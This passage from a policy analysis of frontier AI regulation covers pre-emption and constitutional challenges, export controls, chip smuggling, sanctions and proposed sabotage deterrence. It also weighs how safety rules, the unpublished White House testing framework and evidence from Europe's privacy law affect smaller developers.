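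The effect of pre-emption depends on what replaces the state laws. OpenAI's blueprint would override state rules on frontier risks but keep the requirements they have in common and add federal testing. If a federal law overrode the state rules without adding a federal penalty, American developers would be subject only to voluntary commitments, ordinary lawsuits and whatever Europe enforced.

#### Constitutional challenges

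Developers could also challenge the state laws themselves under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer might compare a compulsory safety framework to those reports. California could answer that a framework describes how a company tests a product, so it is closer to a safety disclosure than to an opinion on a political controversy.

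A rule that requires developers to get approval before they train or release a model could face a First Amendment challenge in American courts. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write but not model weights, because weights are instructions for a machine and do not communicate ideas to people. The main precedent, a 1990s case about encryption software, never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open.

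Even if courts treated releasing a model as speech, Mark and Scher expect them to allow an approval system with proper procedures. Making AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That is difficult when the danger would arise only after several more research steps.

Administrative law is the more practical obstacle to approval. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorize a power this large, so an agency could not create it by reinterpreting an old law. Once authorized, the agency might take longer to write its rules than developers take to build a new generation of models. Congress could reduce this delay by putting the main requirements in the law and letting the agency update technical thresholds quickly.

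### What Washington can already do

The June directive on Mythos and Fable shows how much the government can do without a new law. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from before Trump's second term, explains how such a power works. Export rules define an "export" so broadly that showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count. The Commerce Department can also inform a company by letter that a particular action now needs a license, which can restrict a model much faster than a lawsuit can.

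Export controls have two large gaps as a safety measure. They restrict who receives a technology, so a company can keep training a dangerous model and using it with American staff. They also generally do not cover published software, so a company might escape the license requirement by posting a model's weights for anyone to use.

The Defense Production Act gives the president other powers over industry, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The Biden administration used it to require reports on frontier training. LawAI also considers whether a president could use it to direct scarce chips to developers that met safety conditions, and judges that this would be more aggressive than any past use of the act. Overall, it concludes that existing powers cannot support a full licensing system.

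Companies might try to enforce common limits on each other. Leicht, in Leicht and Singer, points out that if one major developer stayed out of the agreement, almost as much risk could remain as before, and that antitrust law might be used to stop companies from coordinating. The Defense Production Act offers a partial solution, since it gives companies a defense against antitrust suits if they follow a voluntary agreement approved by the president. But a company could still leave the agreement, so Leicht thinks the government would have to turn it into law.

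### Conditions on market access

European law applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, and the Commission is using this reach, since Asian companies were among the 30 that received requests. Its leverage depends on how much a company sells in Europe. If a company with $10 billion in revenue earned $2 billion of it in Europe, leaving would cost far more than a single $300 million fine. The company would probably comply unless compliance cost more than its European profits.

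Collecting a fine is harder when the company has no European assets. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have imposed more than €90 million in fines on Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from online photographs. Clearview has no European office and has largely refused to pay.

Italy's experience with DeepSeek shows that a government can block a company's app without being able to block the model behind it. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company's chatbot, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the model's weights and run it themselves.

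A secret state laboratory sells nothing, so excluding it from foreign markets would not punish it. Governments could threaten to exclude the country's other companies, but that would be a trade sanction against the whole country.

### Denying chips

Chip controls can affect a state laboratory that never sells a model, because it still needs hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the strongest version, in which every new chip would go to a monitored site, suppliers would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to anyone else, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They consider this feasible today because so few companies make the essential parts, and think a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. No government has adopted such a system. American controls restrict certain buyers and products, and other chips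 still reach China legally.

#### Smuggling

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe. At 29,000 chips per run, 140,000 chips would be enough for almost five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each.

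In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,300 chips, a small part of the estimated illegal trade. The same month, Trump said he would allow licensed sales of the H200 to China, which weakened the case for treating that chip as too dangerous to sell.

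Penalties for breaking chip controls are much heavier than those in the state AI laws. A person who deliberately violates export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. In 2025 Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design tools, pleaded guilty to selling them to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million, about three times the value of the sales. But the sales took place between 2015 and 2021, so the university had the tools for years before Cadence was punished.

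Renting chips abroad gives Chinese developers a legal alternative to smuggling. The Commerce Department's November license rule would let the department stop a known customer from renting, but a developer could rent through a company that hid its ownership. The data center's operator would have to check who was really using the chips and report suspicious customers.

#### What controls have done to Chinese AI

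China has a substantial stock of chips despite the controls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that put it at about 1.1 million, which is 5.5 percent of the world total and enough for about 38 training runs at the American threshold. Chip controls therefore cannot keep China from training a model of that size, but they can limit how many such runs Chinese developers carry out, how far they can exceed the threshold and how many people can use the finished models.

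The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese models are only months behind American ones. The chip controls should be judged against what China would have built without them, so the small gap does not by itself show that they have failed. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls probably widened the American lead somewhat, but they also gave China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, which will weaken the controls if it succeeds.

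The current controls also do little to encourage safety, because they apply no matter what rules China adopts. To enforce an agreement, the United States would have to offer chips in return for compliance and be willing to stop deliveries after a violation.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

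China's commerce ministry said one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse. The draft could help by letting officials stop a Chinese company from installing a dangerous model in a foreign data center. It could also make it harder for a developer to escape Chinese rules by moving abroad, the weakness Koonin sees in all national regulation. But the draft controls what leaves China. It does not limit what Chinese laboratories may train at home, and it gives Beijing no power over American developers.

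Chinese and American export rules could also hinder inspections. If showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export, a company might need a license to show its training records to inspectors from the other country. An agreement between the two governments would need an explicit exemption for inspectors.

### Economic sanctions

Sanctions punish a violator by cutting it off from trade, banks or property abroad. The United States can put a foreign organization on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before sending it American technology. A stronger measure freezes the organization's American assets and bars banks from handling its dollar payments. The United States can also threaten to sanction foreign banks that continue to deal with the organization.

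The US Commerce Department can put state laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing. It had added Zhipu, a leading Chinese model developer, two months earlier. Zhipu kept releasing competitive models and sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The export restrictions may have made Zhipu's work slower and more expensive, but they did not stop it.

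Sanctions against governments have a mixed record. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues (2007) studied 204 cases and judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34 percent of them. About half succeeded when the aim was a modest policy change, and roughly 30 percent when the aim was a major one. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier version of the data and counted only five of 115 cases as clear successes, because he thought military force or something else had produced the result in many of the others. A government that regarded frontier AI as essential to its survival would be among the hardest to influence with sanctions. North Korea has continued to build nuclear weapons despite being under UN sanctions since 2006.

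A major power can also retaliate. In September 2025, the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms. In early October, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Sanctions over a suspected training run could likewise provoke retaliation and then be suspended, especially if the evidence was too secret or uncertain to persuade other countries to join.

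### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a deterrent called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It needs neither a treaty nor a trade embargo. If one state came close to AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks, then move on to open cyberattacks, with physical strikes on data centers as a last resort. Because each state would expect this, none would make a bid for dominance.

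Rival states could sabotage a secret military project if they could find it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat is credible because large data centers are vulnerable and a state that expected a rival to dominate it would have a strong reason to attack. They suggest that governments agree on the stages of escalation, build data centers away from cities and give each other enough information to avoid attacks by mistake.

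Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and retaliation comes after it. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack before its rival had done any harm, based on a judgment about what the rival's model might soon be able to do. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI accepted the general approach but argued that the threshold for attacking would have to be clearer and come earlier, because a model that could speed up its own development might leave too little time to react.

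Sabotage may also fail to achieve much. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and better-hidden weapons program. An AI developer that kept backup copies of its model could resume work elsewhere after losing a data center. If each successful attack delayed the work by a month, rivals would need 12 to delay it by a year, and the developer would learn from each one.

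The threat of sabotage could encourage the evasion it is meant to prevent, because a state that expected attacks on its large data centers would have reason to spread its chips across hidden sites, which inspectors would find harder to detect. Sabotage is therefore a poor way to enforce an ordinary training limit, and a mistaken accusation could start a war. Sabotage is more credible as a last resort against a project that another state considers a threat to its survival.

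### Denial and punishment

Chip controls work mainly by denial, making a violation harder to carry out, while fines and sanctions punish the violator afterwards. Sabotage can both hinder a violation and punish the violator.

The invented payoffs used earlier to explain why states race can also show how much punishment and denial each help. Racing undetected was worth 4, holding back was worth 3, and a cheater whose rival detected it got 1. Cheating became worse than holding back once the chance of detection passed one third. If rivals also punished every cheater they detected, lowering its payoff by 2, that threshold would fall to 20 percent. If denial made racing less effective, so that racing undetected was worth 3.3 instead of 4, the threshold would be 13 percent even without punishment.

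A larger prize makes cheating harder to deter. If racing undetected had a value of 10 and rivals detected 30 percent of violations, the punishment would have to exceed 14 on the same scale to deter cheating. Few sanctions would harm a major power enough to outweigh what it expected to gain from dominating the world, so denial would have to reduce that gain before sanctions could deter it.

| Tool | How it works | Whom it reaches | Could it bind a major power? |
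|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Punishment | Companies with assets or sales in the country | No |
| Market access | Punishment | Foreign companies that sell there | Only through its companies |
| Chip controls | Denial | Companies and state laboratories that need imported chips | Partly, until it can make enough chips itself |
| Sanctions | Mostly punishment | Named organizations, or a whole economy | Only with many countries taking part, and at a high cost to them |
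| Sabotage | Denial and punishment | Any project that an enemy can find | Perhaps for a time, with a risk of war |

Chip controls can partly constrain China, which still depends on foreign technology for the best hardware. They would work better against a state with few chips and no chip industry, and worse against the United States. The suppliers with the most leverage over the United States are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which depend on American military protection and so would be very unlikely to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from an American government project. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend mostly on each country's ability to resume the AI race if the other cheated, with restrictions on chips and trade adding pressure.

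### How to tell whether enforcement deters

The number of fines is a poor measure of how well a regulator enforces its rules, because a regulator that imposes none may have deterred violations or failed to detect them. The planted violations that could test outside evaluators would also help distinguish these cases. If evaluators find 90 percent of the planted violations and few real ones, a low number of fines probably reflects good behavior.

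The first European cases offer another test of whether the law changes companies' behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own reasons to secure their test environments after the summer's incidents, so improvements there would be weak evidence of the law's effect. Changes at companies the Commission is not investigating would be better evidence, particularly if they came soon after a fine and mainly at companies with large European sales. No change after a $300 million fine would suggest that the penalty was too small or that companies did not expect the Commission to catch them.

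Differences between laws could also help show whether enforcement works. Starting in January, New York will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If companies report to New York on time but continue to miss requirements that carry no penalty, enforcement is probably making a difference. Several years of reports would make the comparison stronger, because serious incidents may be rare.

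To assess chip controls, investigators could track the price of smuggled chips in China. A price far above the legal price elsewhere would mean that the controls make chips harder to get. If the gap widened after new prosecutions while demand stayed the same, enforcement would probably be working. A shrinking gap could mean that smuggling had become easier or that Chinese chips had improved.

Deterrence between states is the hardest to measure, because when a government decides against a secret training run, there is nothing to observe. The best available test would be a smaller agreement with a known penalty, such as stopping chip deliveries to a country that refuses an inspection. If a government that refused inspectors let them in after deliveries stopped, and did so again in later disputes, that would be evidence that the same penalty might support a limit on training.

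## Do safety requirements keep smaller developers out?

A rule strict enough to restrain OpenAI or Google could cost more than a small company can afford. Critics of frontier AI rules, including Kratsios, argue that safety requirements therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Economists call such an obstacle to new firms a barrier to entry. Few small developers come near the thresholds in today's state laws, so those laws cost them little. Stricter proposals could cost them much more, and a rule can also hurt them by changing what their customers buy.

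### A fixed cost and a step

Many compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. Every developer needs one safety framework, one incident reporting system and one yearly audit. If these cost $2 million a year, a developer with 20 employees pays about as much as one with 20,000.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone must comply | Share if only companies above $500 million must comply |
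|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0 |
| $100 million | 2% | 0 |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The exemption removes the burden where it is heaviest, but the burden begins all at once at $500 million in revenue. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit would need another $10 million in sales to make up for the $2 million. If it expected to finish the year at $503 million, it would gain by delaying some sales until January. Many French labor rules similarly start to apply at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that France has far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. The incentive to stay below the threshold is weaker for AI companies because they grow so fast. One that doubles its revenue every year goes from $500 million to $510 million in about ten days.

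The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, 1 percent short of the American threshold, would escape every duty in the state laws and lose almost no capability. A large company could do this as easily as a small one.

### Who is above the thresholds

The heavier duties apply only to developers above both the revenue and computation thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably are, though companies no longer publish how much computation they use. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA far exceed the revenue threshold and would face the same duties if they trained one large enough model. Each of these companies may train several models, so the roughly 30 models forecast to exceed the computation threshold by 2027 may come from fewer than 30 developers.

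Smaller, academic and open-weight developers have mostly stayed well below the compute threshold. The figures in the table are based on six operations per token for each parameter that a model uses on that token. Mistral's figure is an estimate by Epoch AI.

| Developer | Open-weight model | Training computation (FLOP) | Fraction of the American threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, a Seattle nonprofit | OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1/85 |
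| Arcee, an American start-up | Trinity Large (2026) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1/75 |
| Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up | Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1/33 |
| Swiss public institutions | Apertus (2025) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1/16 |
| Mistral, a French company | Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1/5 |

These developers' newer models may have used more computation. If the Swiss institutions quadrupled their computation each year, roughly the rate at which the largest training runs have grown, they would reach the threshold two years after Apertus. Arcee would take a little over three. But if the Swiss budget stayed the same and chips delivered 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, the institutions would need more than ten years. Small developers will cross the threshold soon only if they raise a lot of money. Mistral has already crossed Europe's lower threshold of 10^25, which has no revenue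 test.

Revenue is a poor measure of size for some developers. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year, so California would presumably treat it as a large developer if one of its laboratories trained a frontier model on a modest research grant. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell yet would count as small.

### Compliance and the cost of training

A developer renting 2023-generation chips at $3 an hour would pay about $210 million for a training run of 10^26 operations, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would exceed $1 billion by 2027. Such estimates depend heavily on the method. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, counting electricity and the wear on the chips,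 while Stanford's AI Index used rental prices and put it at $78 million.

Estimates of compliance costs are rarer and rougher. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used three language models to estimate how many hours of work an earlier version of New York's act would create. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between about $210,000 and $560,000. The hypothetical $2 million is therefore probably too high for the disclosure laws, even with an audit added.

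Even $2 million of paperwork would add only about 1 percent to the cost of the $210 million run, so paperwork alone is unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train a frontier model. A run at Europe's threshold would cost about $21 million, and the same $2 million would add nearly 10 percent. Europe's maximum fine is also larger relative to sales for small companies, because it is never below €15 million. For a company with €10 million in annual turnover, that equals 18 months of sales, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

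Delays could cost far more than paperwork. A start-up that spends $10 million a month on staff and chips would spend about $20 million during a 60-day wait. Not all of that would be wasted, since its researchers could do other work, but a company with one product has less other work to do than Google does. Federal proposals that limit the pace of development would therefore probably create a higher barrier than those that require documents and audits.

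### The dispute over the federal testing framework

The Trump administration's framework for voluntary reviews under Order 14409 set off the year's main argument about small developers. Officials briefed companies on it at the White House on August 4. Attendees included Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. Both reports could be accurate if only a few smaller companies attended.

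The administration did not publish the framework, so its contents are known mainly from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition, and it excludes open-weight models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

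Participants would also have to keep the model in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, log everyone who used it and limit their employees' access. These requirements would be hardest for a small laboratory whose researchers all depended on one model.

Many small developers were unhappy even though, on this description, the burden falls on their largest competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that they worried customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed, and that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. A review is a burden, but it also works as a seal of approval, so an exempt developer loses the sale if a bank's security team will buy only reviewed models.

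Secrecy makes this worse because only companies that have read the criteria can prepare for them while still training their models. Stan (2026) makes this complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The September letter that ARI helped lead warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. It was signed by 28 groups, including ones as different as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued to obtain the framework, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished on September 10.

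#### The open-weight exemption

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people alter the model and connect it to new tools, so a test of the original may be out of date within days. He thinks mandatory testing would favor the largest companies, which can absorb months of legal and compliance costs, and would help China by slowing American open models. He would instead test risky systems as they run, with their tools and network access.

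Oktenli is right that one test cannot show that every later version is safe. But the developer cannot recall published weights, so the last chance to keep a dangerous model from spreading is before release. The test only needs to show whether the original model is too dangerous to publish, including after someone has removed its safeguards.

Open-weight developers and small firms sometimes have different interests. *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* (Rigsby) describes a letter signed by Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta, among others. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, so it gains when those models spread. An exemption for open weights therefore benefits NVIDIA as well as start-ups like Arcee.

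Critics also pointed out that the framework leaves out the Chinese open models that worry US officials most. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. A Chinese laboratory would probably not give the US government an unreleased model under a voluntary scheme, so the exemption's main safety drawback is that officials do not see powerful American open models before release.

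The administration soon began to reconsider. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies at the August 4 meeting that the administration might add open-weight models. By August 13, the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), which relayed a WIRED report. Including them would close much of the safety gap and give open developers access to the seal of approval, but those developers would also bear the costs of the review.

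### Whether the leading companies want rules that protect them

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this was normal, and that industries often seek regulation to keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups.

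Amodei replied that Anthropic sells its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported the exemption for smaller companies in California's law. OpenAI answers a similar suspicion in its blueprint, where it says it aims to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law" and proposes compulsory testing only for the most capable models.

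The exemption is good evidence against the charge as it applies to California's law, since a company trying to block new competitors would not ask legislators to exempt them. Amodei's limits on the pace of development would also hold back the leaders most, at least at first, and give others time to catch up. But start-ups that buy a model from Anthropic are in a different position from those that want to replace it. Much of the current law requires what the leading companies already did voluntarily, so it adds little to their work, while a competitor that grows past the thresholds has to build the same systems from scratch.

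Two of the proposals could help the leaders more directly. Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation is aimed at China, but a general ban on training with another model's outputs would also deprive small American developers of a cheap way to catch up. OpenAI's blueprint would stop federal agencies from buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. If CAISI missed its evaluation deadline, the developer could release the model, but the blueprint does not make clear whether an agency could then buy it. A company waiting for its first evaluation might lose federal customers to one whose models CAISI had already tested.

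None of this reveals the companies' motives. A rule can benefit the companies that propose it and still make a dangerous release less likely, so legislators need to know how much it would affect competition. The best measurements of this effect come from other industries.

### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the closest thing to a large experiment on this question. It regulates how organizations handle personal data and applies to firms of all sizes, with limited exemptions.

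App developers seem to have reacted strongly to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, adds that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. The law therefore also kept out apps that people would have used. But it reached the whole store at the same time, so other changes in 2018 could explain part of the drop.

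Investment fell as well. In a 2018 working paper, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after the law took effect. They found that, relative to the United States, Europe had about 18 percent fewer deals a week and the average European deal raised about 40 percent less. These were effects over a few months. If investors moved some of their money from Europe to America, the comparison would exaggerate how much investment the law destroyed.

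The studies of market concentration bear most directly on the complaint about "government-approved" models. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, recorded which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of vendors by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, partly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and similarly found that most vendors lost market share while Google gained, according to a summary by PYMNTS.

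Some of the effect faded. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many vendors as before, according to AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*, but this does not show whether small vendors regained their share.

The findings on apps and investment apply poorly to today's frontier rules, because those rules exempt almost everyone below the frontier. They better indicate what could happen if legislators dropped the exemptions, or left the thresholds unchanged until cheaper computing had brought hundreds of firms above them. The findings on concentration are more applicable, because websites chose which vendors to drop and kept the well-known ones when using a small supplier began to look risky. Customers could treat small AI developers the same way even if no rule applied to those developers.

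### What security rules did to small contractors

The American security regimes that Mitch and colleagues compared are closer to frontier AI rules in purpose, since several were meant to prevent disasters or protect secrets. Many firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, reported that the rules on classified information and on defense contractors' cybersecurity were significant barriers to federal work. Firms had to keep paying after the first year to upgrade their systems, update their security plans and train their staff. Some gave up defense work or never sought it. Where the government could not relax the requirements, it offered small businesses free advice and training.

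Flexible rules are sometimes no easier for small organizations to follow than detailed ones. American health privacy law lets each provider assess its own risks and choose suitable protections, but smaller providers struggled because they lacked the experts to do this. California's act similarly requires each large developer to write its own framework. A new company might find it cheaper to follow a detailed template than to design a framework, although the template's fixed requirements may fit its systems badly.

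The study also shows that letting firms certify their own compliance saves them money but can leave security gaps undetected. The Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Audits of a sample in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, and the department later required outside assessments for many contractors.

The evidence on barriers comes mainly from what firms reported, so it does not show how many firms the rules drove out. A contractor that finds defense rules too expensive can sell to other customers instead, but a developer cannot avoid a general AI law that way. The comparison with defense contracting is most useful for rules on protecting model weights, which would require much the same locked rooms, vetted staff and regular tests as defense rules do.

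### Ways to lighten the burden

| Remedy | How it helps small developers | What it could cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Removes the cost | Nobody has to check a dangerous model from an exempt firm |
| Duties that rise with size | Replaces one large step with several small ones | Checks are weakest at firms with the least experience |
| Publicly funded testing | Moves the cost to taxpayers | Queues and hurried tests if the budget is too small |
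| Shared auditors | Splits the cost of developing tests | The same mistake can affect every client |

Exempting small firms is the simplest remedy and the one legislators have used most. It is safe only as long as those firms cannot build dangerous models, which is becoming harder to assume. Nolan reports that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left in August to found Discovery Loop, a start-up whose investors include Alphabet. Alphabet will also provide the start-up's computing power for at least the first year. Unless Alphabet controlled such a company, Alphabet's revenue would probably not count as the company's own. California's act would then not require the company to have a safety framework, or fine it for failing to report an incident, even if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations that could guide a novice through making a biological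 weapon.

A test based on spending would fix part of this. The version of New York's act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing, regardless of revenue. That would cover a well-funded start-up but exempt a university with a small research project. It still wouldn't cover a firm that spent little to remove the safeguards from someone else's open model, or one that reached dangerous capabilities at low cost as training methods improved.

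Duties that rise with a developer's size would make growth less costly. A developer with $50 million in revenue might report incidents and secure its weights, one with $200 million might also publish a framework, and only the largest would pay for an audit. But a developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, and a firm of 20 people may have no full-time security staff. The federal program that approves cloud services ranks them by how much harm a breach could do. AI rules could similarly base the most demanding duties on what a model can do, and use size only to decide who pays.

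Public money could then cover the difference. Suppose each developer paid 0.4 percent of its revenue toward the imagined $2 million cost, up to the full amount. A company with $10 million in revenue would pay $40,000 and the government $1.96 million. Supporting ten such companies would cost taxpayers $19.6 million a year, roughly twice the most that CAISI's predecessor received for 2024. If Congress provided less, small developers would have to wait for their tests. When the cloud program's approvals fell behind in this way, some agencies used services it had not authorized.

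Auditors could also spread the cost of tests among their clients. If a good set of biological tests cost $5 million to develop, ten developers could share it for $500,000 each. OpenAI also wants common standards so that one audit can satisfy several jurisdictions. But if a shared test misses a danger, every company's audit will miss it. Mitch and colleagues describe how independent researchers found that some scanners used to check payment-card security did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Regulators could reduce that risk by having a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests.

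Government-funded capability tests, with no exemption for small firms, would give the most safety for the least harm to competition. The remaining paperwork could stay limited to large companies. Any delay would still hurt a small developer, so the government would have to finish its tests quickly.

### Data that would settle the dispute

As the New York and Illinois laws take effect, regulators could start by asking developers to report how many hours they spent on compliance, what they paid auditors and how long compliance delayed their releases. Paperwork would be a weak reason to oppose the laws if a company with just over $500 million in revenue spent $300,000 on compliance, but critics would have a much stronger case if it spent $20 million and postponed its models by months.

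Comparing the number of training runs just below and just above the threshold would show whether developers were avoiding it. Suppose researchers found 15 models within 10 percent of 10^26 operations, 12 below the threshold and three above. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, 12 or more would fall below it less than 2 percent of the time. The researchers would need figures from the developers, since outside estimates of computation are often wrong by more than 10 percent.

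It will be harder to measure how many companies never start because of the rules. Economists could compare investment in new AI developers in states or countries with and without strict rules, as Jia, Jin and Wagman did for privacy rules. A comparison between American states would be weak, because state laws apply to models offered in the state, wherever the developer is based. With so few frontier developers, one large investment could also change the result.

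Contracts would provide the best evidence on whether the seal of approval keeps smaller developers out. Banks and federal agencies could disclose whether they required a government-reviewed model and how many bids they rejected for lacking one. CAISI or the White House could publish how many small and open-weight developers asked for a review, how many got one and how long they waited. If small developers got reviews as quickly as OpenAI and lost no more contracts than before, the fear of a closed market of approved models would look exaggerated.
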